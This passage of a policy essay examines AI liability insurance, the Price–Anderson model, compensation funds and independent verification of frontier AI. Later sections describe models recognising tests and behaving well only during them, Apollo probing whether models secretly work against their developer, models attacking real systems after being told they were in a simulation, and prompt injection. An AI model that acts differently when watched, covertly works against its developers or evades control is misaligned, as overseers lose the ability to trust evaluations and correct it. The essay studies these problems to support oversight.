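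All of this depends on whether the insurer can observe the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer saves nothing by taking the precaution. The developer may then be less careful than it was without insurance, because the insurer now pays for losses that would have come out of the developer's own $5 billion. Economists call this moral hazard. Partial observation may not be enough either. If the insurer doubts that the precaution works and credits only half of its effect, it would cut the premium by $1.25 million, and the developer would turn the precaution down.

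Insurers therefore inspect their policyholders. In the hospital's case, an insurer could refuse to renew the developer's policy until it saw the records of the hacking test. Unlike the hospital, the insurer would not have to wait for an attack, and the policy could give it a right to see documents that an attorney general might not know to ask for.

### Boilers and computer networks

Steam boilers are the classic case of inspection by an insurer. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year, selling insurance and inspection together. Its engineers examined customers' boilers and listed the necessary repairs, and the company could refuse to cover an owner who did not make them. It traditionally spent more on inspections than on claims.

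Boilers suited this approach because an engineer could find corrosion or a faulty safety valve by looking, and explosions were common enough to show which defects mattered. The engineers' experience also informed the national boiler code that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 1915, and many states now accept insurers' inspections as meeting their legal requirements. But insurance alone did not solve the problem. Explosions were still frequent in 1905, when one at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and led the state to adopt compulsory boiler rules.

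Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, had a much weaker effect for most of its history. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined more than 200 sets of documents that insurers had filed with American states. Many of the insurers charged a flat rate or based the price mainly on the customer's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for security measures, which they usually learned about from a questionnaire. A company that improved its security might therefore pay the same premium as before.

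Competition helps explain this. An insurer that asks intrusive questions may lose the customer to one that doesn't, and if it pays for research into better security, its rivals can use the results. Hackers also change their methods, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Insurers became stricter after a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020 caused them heavy losses. They raised prices sharply, and many refused to cover companies without basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

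For insurers, AI models are more like computer networks than boilers. They change often, attackers look for ways around their safeguards, and an inspector can't see a dangerous ability as easily as rust on a boiler. If insurers also become strict about AI only after heavy losses, they will be too late to prevent the accidents that matter most.

### The Price–Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the main precedent for insuring a rare catastrophe. Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957, when the industry was new and many people believed companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. In 2024, Congress extended the Act through 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for every large commercial reactor, plus a surcharge.

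| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared industry layer | Every large reactor in the country, up to $158 million each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same reactors, up to $7.9 million each | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress, if it chooses | No fixed amount |

The total is about $16.3 billion for 95 reactors. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, $15.35 billion plus a surcharge of $743 million, because it counts 94 reactors. The difference is one closed reactor, at San Onofre in California, which was still in the pool in 2025 according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

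A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the primary cover. Sites with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million for it in 2025. The $500 million limit covers the whole life of the site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, so each claim reduces what is left.

Operators pay nothing into the shared layer until an accident costs more than the primary insurance can cover. The Act also limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, or about $2.3 billion for the whole industry, so operators would need more than six years to pay the full amount. Victims of the worst accidents could therefore wait years for money the law guarantees them.

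Under the Act's unusual form of strict liability, the operator must waive most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The Act calls such a release an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC has never declared one, and it decided that even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not qualify.

Liability is exclusive when the law directs every claim to one company. In many countries, victims of a nuclear accident can sue only the operator. The American system achieves a similar result through insurance, because the operator's cover also protects anyone else who is liable, such as the company that designed the reactor. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, argues that this makes claims quicker to settle, and describes the waived defences as a type of "no-fault" coverage.

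The insurance worked well at Three Mile Island. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, which some did. The insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 people and families. They paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. No American accident has ever exceeded the primary layer, so the shared layer is untested.

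The shared layer also gives operators a reason to watch one another, since any of them could owe $158 million for an accident at another operator's plant. Trout describes a case in which a utility's managers ignored warnings from the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute then sent the warnings to the company's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The insurers' engineers also inspect plants, but government inspectors oversee every reactor, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record comes from insurance.

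### Copying the nuclear system for AI

Trout proposes a similar system for frontier AI. It would apply to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, would have to carry insurance, and would be the only company victims could sue.

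Trout expects insurers in this market to take safety more seriously than cyber insurers did. The risks would be so large that insurers would have to pool their money, as they do for nuclear power, and a pool has no competitors to undercut it or copy its research. Customers who disliked inspections could not leave, because the law would require them to be insured. Since major accidents are rare, the pool could not base its prices on past claims, so it would have to study how a model might fail and monitor developers closely. It would also have a reason to lobby for stricter regulation, which would reduce its expected losses.

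This answers the problem of competition well, but it doesn't show that an insurer could measure the risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump or a valve fails and combine these rates into a probability of failure for the whole plant. Nobody can yet do this for an AI model. A pool that cannot distinguish a safe developer from a reckless one will charge them similar premiums, however carefully it inspects them. A monopoly could also overcharge. Trout suggests regulating its premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

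The shared layer would be harder to copy because there are so few frontier developers. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, but six frontier developers would have to pay $2.5 billion each. That is half of what the developer in the example owns, and it would owe the money because of a rival's mistake. Developers might respond by watching one another, as nuclear operators do, or they might lobby to keep the amounts low.

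Exclusive liability also has a drawback. In the hospital's case, the software firm that built the office assistant would owe nothing for a Critical AI Occurrence, even if it had switched off a safeguard. A deployer still decides who can use the product and which systems it can reach. Trout cites research suggesting that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, which may be true of a highly autonomous agent. A statute could keep a single source of payment for victims and let the developer recover money from a reckless deployer.

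### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price–Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy, because nuclear companies do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It puts the liability limit for a similar accident at an American plant at about $48 billion. Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers or the victims should bear the rest.

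Trout replies that every company's liability is already limited to what it can pay. A cap well above that amount, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, makes developers pay for more of the harm than they would under ordinary tort law. The earlier example supports him. Without insurance, the developer could not pay for $95 billion of the harm, which leaves the public with an expected loss of $9.5 million a year. A $50 billion cap with full insurance reduces that expected loss to $5 million a year.

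The reply fails for a company that could pay more than the cap. If a developer has $200 billion, a $50 billion cap removes half its liability for the same accident. It would then refuse a $3 million precaution that halves the risk, because its premium would fall by only $2.5 million, even though society's expected losses would fall by $5 million.

Trout also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers scale back their work but not take more care, since there is a limit to how much safety they can buy. But if a developer would abandon a project once it had to pay for all of the expected harm, the project may not be worth the risk. Weil's case for strict liability is based on the same point.

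Several countries require nuclear insurance without capping liability. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, operators of nuclear power plants must have financial security of €2.5 billion in Germany, €1.2 billion in Switzerland and ¥120 billion in Japan, but their liability is unlimited in all three countries. Unlimited liability puts all of an operator's own assets at risk, but it did not produce enough money after Fukushima, and the Japanese government had to provide funds. For AI, a legislature could likewise limit the amount of insurance a developer has to buy without capping its liability. Insurers would still know the most they could lose, and their need to know this is the strongest practical reason for a liability cap.

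The amount of cover available may be a bigger obstacle than the cap. American nuclear operators must buy the maximum liability insurance commercially available, which is $500 million per site after almost seventy years of experience with reactors. Private insurers are unlikely to offer $50 billion, a hundred times as much, for a technology they understand far less well, so the government would probably have to back most of it. Trout accepts that some AI risks are uninsurable and expects the state to cover them. If the state charges developers too little for that protection, it is still subsidizing them.

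### A fund in place of lawsuits

A compensation fund goes further than insurance because it pays victims regardless of who was at fault. The best-known American example is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine in the early 1980s drove some manufacturers out of the market and officials feared shortages. A tax on each dose funds the program at 75 cents per disease prevented, so a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25.

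An injured person files a claim against the government in a federal court, where a specialist judge called a special master decides it. The programme presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in a table and appeared within a certain time. The table has included, for example, a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccination. People with other injuries have to prove causation, but nobody has to prove that the vaccine was defective or the manufacturer careless. The programme limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000 and pays the same amount for a death.

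Claimants must go through the programme before they can sue a manufacturer. They can reject its decision and go to court, but few lawsuits are possible because the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the 1986 Act bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

The vaccine programme delivers a much larger share of its money to victims than lawsuits do. In the malpractice claims that Studdert and colleagues examined, patients kept roughly 55% of all the money spent, after paying their own lawyers about 35% of their compensation. *Asbestos Litigation*, a RAND study by Carroll and colleagues (2005), found a lower share for asbestos claimants, who had received about 42% of the money that defendants and their insurers spent. About 90% of the vaccine programme's payments have gone to injured people and about 10% to their lawyers, though including the government's costs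 of running the programme would lower the 90% somewhat. The programme pays the lawyers separately, even for many claims that fail, so victims keep their full awards.

The fund does little to make vaccines safer, however. A vaccine carries the same tax whether it causes many injuries or almost none, and the programme does not investigate whether the manufacturer was careless. That is acceptable for vaccines because the Food and Drug Administration must approve each one before sale and can order it off the market. No US regulator has comparable powers over frontier AI, so a fund that replaced lawsuits would remove one of the few financial reasons developers have to be careful.

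A narrower fund would avoid most of that loss. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposed "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the schemes that protect customers when a financial firm fails. The AI industry would pay for all or part of them. They would compensate people who had little chance of winning a lawsuit because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or because the case would be too expensive or complex to bring. Ordinary liability would continue alongside them. When nobody could have foreseen a harm, the threat of a lawsuit could not have prompted anyone to prevent it, so paying from a fund sacrifices little deterrence.

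Someone would still have to decide which injuries an AI system had caused. The vaccine table draws on decades of medical research and on records of who received which dose. There is no similar evidence for AI harms, such as how often long conversations with a chatbot lead to psychosis. A fund could more easily begin with harms that are easy to trace, such as an intrusion that a developer can link to its model through its logs.

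### The AI insurance market in 2026

While academics debate whether to make AI cover compulsory, many insurers have been cutting it back. Commercial general liability insurance, a standard business policy, used to cover many losses involving AI because it did not mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" to the hacking losses that insurers unintentionally covered about twenty years ago. Insurers eventually excluded those losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cyber insurance. They have little data on past AI losses, and they worry that one error could produce thousands of identical claims at once.

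In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Of the two narrower versions, one removes only the personal and advertising cover, and the other applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

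By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use these exclusions or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many customers have it in their policies. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler in July that it would not be clear how widely the exclusions were being used until policies came up for renewal. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that many other policies still did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

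The broadest exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase courts often read broadly. In the hospital's case, if a patient sued the software firm whose office assistant helped the attacker, the firm's insurer could refuse to pay. A rich firm that has to pay its own damages might become more careful, but a small one might go bankrupt and leave the patient with nothing. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

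Ordinary American insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but the Price–Anderson Act provides other cover for them. AI has no such replacement. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed and supervised insurer, restored the cover that AI exclusions removed.

Companies can buy some specialised policies for AI risks. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 a start-up called Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by an AI product's mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) connects insurance most closely with verification. According to Fortune (2025), it launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic, and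 aimed to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents.

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls on subjects such as security, reliability and privacy, and outside auditors check whether a company meets them. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the controls cover risks that older certificates leave out, such as unauthorised actions by an agent and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, obtained insurance for its agents along with the certificate. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance, reports in *Schellman CEO* that AIUC and the American accountants' professional body announced a joint service in 2026 that combines AIUC-1 with a widely used security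 audit and retests agents every quarter.

This arrangement could allow insurance to improve safety, because the audit lets an insurer observe a company's precautions, and frequent retesting suits products that change often. An insurer also loses money if it relies on a careless audit, which may partly offset the conflict of interest of a company paying for its own certificate. But the standard was only introduced in 2025, so insurers have had little time to learn whether certified agents lead to fewer claims. If they do not adjust premiums as they learn, AIUC-1 could end up like the questionnaires that early cyber insurers used.

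AIUC-1 also concerns the everyday failures of business agents, while the case for compulsory insurance rests on accidents too large for a developer to pay for. Cover on that scale is scarce even for the biggest developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, and that one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. At the odds in the earlier example, $300 million of accurately priced cover would cost $30,000 a year, and a developer that halved its risk would save $15,000.

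## What an independent verification organisation does

Insurers and attorneys general can respond to a skipped test only if someone checks whether the developer ran it. Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want licensed private experts to do the checking. The idea is a narrower version of an older proposal for private regulators.

### From regulatory markets to IVOs

In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. They thought governments lacked the technical knowledge to write detailed rules and could not update them quickly enough. A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it using their own methods of supervision. Developers would have to pay for this oversight, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers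 Hire Their Own Referees* explains, but they could choose between competing regulators. Competition should lead regulators to find cheaper and better methods, and a regulator that attracted clients by being lenient would lose its licence once those clients had too many accidents.

That threat works only if accidents are common enough for the government to compare regulators. It could soon see that cars overseen by one regulator crashed more than those overseen by another. But if the goal is to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic, a strict regulator and a lax one will have the same perfect record until the first epidemic happens.

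Like Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, IVOs would hold licences and compete, but they would have less power. They would only examine AI systems and report on them, not supervise companies. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, describes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* a system in which government sets safety standards, licensed bodies verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in. It insists that IVOs should test models with their own tools, which it compares to crash-testing a car, and not just check a company's paperwork. In the hospital's case, an Illinois auditor would look for records of the hacking test that the developer had promised, while an IVO of the kind Fathom wants would run a hacking test itself.

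Several other bodies do related work, and the table shows what each might do about the hacking test.

| Body | Its job | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Writes criteria and methods | Defines what a hacking test must include |
| Accreditor | Approves and reviews verifiers | Checks that the testers are competent |
| IVO | Examines a defined system | Tests one version of the model and reports the result |
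| Consultant | Advises the company | Helps the developer fix the weakness |
| Government regulator | Enforces the law | Orders the developer to fix or withdraw the model |

Kalkar and colleagues want to keep these jobs separate so that nobody applies rules they wrote or evaluates their own work. They would forbid IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, because an IVO that had helped design a safeguard would be reluctant to report that it failed.

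Industry proposals do not always follow these divisions. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a "standards body" that would also test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's own regulator. An organisation like that would have no competitors, so developers could not choose a more lenient one and nobody could turn to a stricter one.

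### One verification from start to finish

Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed design for how an IVO should work, but many of the institutions it relies on do not exist yet. Suppose an IVO follows this design to examine the office assistant from the hospital's case before the software firm puts it on sale.

The IVO first defines the scope of the evaluation. It records the exact version of the model, the other software connected to it, the intended and excluded uses, the likely users, the safeguards, and anything it will not examine. Its finding applies only within that scope. Some uses may not need an IVO. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts emails and screens job applicants, where only the screening might justify an outside check.

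Next, the IVO writes a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence it will need to reach a conclusion. It files the plan before testing starts and explains any later change. This stops an evaluator from running twenty tests and reporting only the three that the product passed. The IVO can still investigate unexpected results, but its report must distinguish planned tests from those added later.

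The IVO then needs information from two companies. The developer has the training records, earlier test results, details of the safeguards and staff who can explain them. The software firm will have usage logs, complaints and incident reports once people use the product. A developer may see little reason to help check somebody else's product. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company for its data, could not give the state's auditors complete and timely records about its own algorithm. They would therefore require developers to share what an IVO needs, under confidentiality agreements and in secure facilities. A company could object to a request and offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision.

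Testing has to involve many attempts, because a model can respond differently to the same request. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* gives this as a reason why a single successful test proves little. A rule of thumb from statistics shows how much repetition helps. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent attempts, then with 95% confidence:

true failure rate < 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 clean attempts, the tester can be fairly sure that the assistant fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 clean attempts, and even then a product that handles a million requests a day could fail almost 100 times daily. These estimates assume that the test requests resemble real ones. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, advises evaluators to state whether a test represents typical users, experts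 or malicious users. An attacker will look for the one request in a million that works, so clean results from ordinary requests are weak evidence that the hospital is safe from attack.

The report then lists what passed, what failed and what the IVO could not assess. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding. Otherwise, a developer with a damaging test result could withhold it and hope the IVO would pass the product on the remaining evidence. The finding only discourages withholding if insurers, buyers and regulators count it against the developer. If they treat it as neutral, the developer will still prefer it to a failure.

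For each serious problem, the independent verification organisation (IVO) describes what it saw and what evidence would show that the company has fixed it. For example, it might report that the company's AI assistant helped testers break into a practice network in 12 of 500 attempts. The company can correct the fault or dispute the finding, and a panel of other IVOs can review a technical dispute. After a correction, the IVO repeats the relevant tests, checks that the repair has not broken another safeguard, and keeps any remaining problem in the record.

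An IVO reports its findings in tiers. The company it examined and the body that oversees IVOs receive the full report, and a regulator or court can obtain it when the company has to correct something. When a report draws on both companies' information, each sees the findings about its own system but not the other's secrets. Standards writers receive anonymous data about common failures. The public gets a short statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limitations, so the hospital's managers would probably read only that.

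The finding becomes outdated when the system changes. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so an annual check could be about six releases out of date by the next one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every finding should list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If the software firm later let the assistant run programs on a customer's network, for example, the old result would no longer count. The paper also proposes combining occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings that can change overnight.

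### How much an auditor takes on trust

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. One may have read the developer's summary, while the other searched the developer's computers and interviewed its engineers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

They consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a single system. At AAL-2, auditors have more access to confidential material, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet technically or organisationally possible, auditors would rely even less on the company's word, and at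 AAL-4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to affect their conclusions.

In the hospital's case, an AAL-1 auditor might accept a document stating that the hacking test took place. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to ask for the raw results and talk to the people who ran it. A determined developer could still fake the results or coach the staff. Current audits are therefore much better at catching carelessness and wishful thinking than fraud, which strengthens the case for making it a crime to lie to a verifier.

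Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a specific product or service, and warn against applying it to the developer in general. The narrower approach gives a buyer more information about the product it is considering, but would miss failures during internal testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

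*Frontier AI Auditing* lists 48 authors, some of whom work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. These authors have a professional interest in a larger market for audits. They also have more experience of examining frontier models from outside than almost anyone else, and they estimate that the strongest kinds of audit are not yet possible.

### Evaluators inside the developers

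Outside evaluators were already testing frontier models before any state had a scheme for IVOs. They usually complained about access and time. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum issued a set of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. Kalkar and colleagues cite it for evidence that developers withheld information about their models and demanded results on very short deadlines. The access AEF-1 covers includes seeing a system's intermediate states as well as its final answers. It also bars evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their close relatives own shares. AEF-1 gives evaluators a common position in negotiations, but it cannot force a developer to agree.

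In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, test some of their internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR could read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The companies could decide which of their confidential evidence was made public.

In September, Dario Amodei made a much larger promise, committing Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to a statement quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work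 inside the banks they oversee. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

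OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. It will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether demanding tests provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.
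- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans to test the systems that monitor models.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is the fourth assessor.

Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that access to selected models and records is less than an employee has, and so falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil a different promise, the White House accord that AI companies signed in the autumn. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. That seems right, since an assessor whose main audience is the company's own staff is closer to a consultant than to a verifier. This work is the closest existing test of how an IVO would operate, although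 the assessors are not acting as IVOs because none of it needs a government licence.

The first results suggest that access makes a difference. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty and described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered how close the figure was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

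A developer may also revise a report after an evaluator has read it. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the same section of Anthropic's February risk report. The first covers the report as METR originally received it, and the second reflects changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended the first to readers, and an appendix to each review explains how the two differ.

### Who decides what the public reads

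Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), in private talks Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets. They discussed having company employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

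Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, while it reviews and approves reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports and said it usually removes only confidential details.

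Redactions can leave readers with very little of the evidence behind a verifier's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could state its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep information from competitors. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can therefore tell how much is missing, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

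Letting outsiders examine the evidence matters more for AI than for company accounts. Investors can rely on an accountant's short opinion because accountants largely agree on how to measure profit. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while the field relies on judgements that outsiders cannot examine.

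OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also bars Apollo from publishing something it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that nobody ran a promised hacking test, OpenAI refuses to confirm this, and the records are ambiguous, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule prevents one employee's misunderstanding from being published as fact. It also restricts the use of employees' accounts, which are the evidence most likely to expose a missing test because a test that never took place leaves few documents.

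Companies have legitimate secrets, including some that would help criminals as well as competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports if the full version goes to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. Kalkar and colleagues would always send the full version to the body that oversees IVOs. Either rule would let someone other than the evaluator and the responsible managers see the redacted evidence. The voluntary arrangements of 2026 have no public oversight body to receive the full reports.

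### What a pass proves

A pass is evidence that the evaluator looked for certain problems in one version of a system and did not find them. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a problem that existed:

chance of danger after a pass = *P* × (1 − *D*) ÷ [*P* × (1 − *D*) + (1 − *P*)]

Here *P* is the chance, before the test, that the model is dangerous, and *D* is the chance that the test catches a dangerous model. The formula assumes that a safe model always passes. Suppose *P* is 10%.

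| Chance that the test catches a dangerous model | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 6.3% |
| 0% | 10% |

Models that recognise tests can move an evaluator down this table by reducing the share of dangerous models it catches. If half of all dangerous models noticed the test and behaved well during it, a test that would otherwise catch 80% of them would catch only 40%. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge* reports that Apollo tested for this awareness in 2025. In 58% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of knowing it was in a test, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Recognising a test does not prove that a model would behave worse outside it, but it does make good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

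The hacking incidents of 2026 involved the opposite mistake, in that Anthropic's models attacked real systems after being told they were in a simulation. An evaluator therefore has to study what models do when nobody is testing them. For this reason, Apollo's plan includes records of internal use, and access to training data and chains of thought is worth arguing over. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model cannot check any of this.

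The tests may also measure the wrong thing. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a developer's training may simply have taught its models to do well on the usual benchmarks. She considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, partly because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute. In a discussion summarised by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), government evaluators noted that evaluations such as public benchmarks do not always measure risk.

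Her criticism applies more to some questions than to others. An IVO can reliably establish whether a company ran a test, who had access to a model's weights, or whether a test network was connected to the internet. It can measure with moderate confidence how well a model hacks, though a better tester might draw out more ability. It cannot yet establish that a model will never turn against its developer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest dividing safety criteria into those that evaluators can already measure and those they cannot, and adding requirements as methods improve. A certificate that only called a model "safe" would hide these differences in confidence, so an IVO would have to admit when no reliable method existed for a question.

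Qualified evaluators are also scarce. According to an article in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies that build the models. Many outside assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press describes their funding as brittle. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one of them could lose an experienced evaluator under a rule against embedding at two companies at once. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, and a leading developer typically releases about two models in that time.

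The field is also so small that evaluators and developers often know one another and share assumptions about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues fear this will create an intellectual "monoculture". *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes. Training programmes and professional exams would bring in new people, but nobody has yet set up an organisation to certify AI evaluators.

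### Catastrophes or products in use

With so few evaluators, a government has to decide what they should look at first. Most American proposals concentrate on frontier models and catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues think this neglects the harms that people already suffer. They point to Anthropic's draft bill, which sets its threshold at an event that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An attack that closed one hospital for a week would probably fall below both figures, as would a teenager's suicide encouraged by a chatbot.

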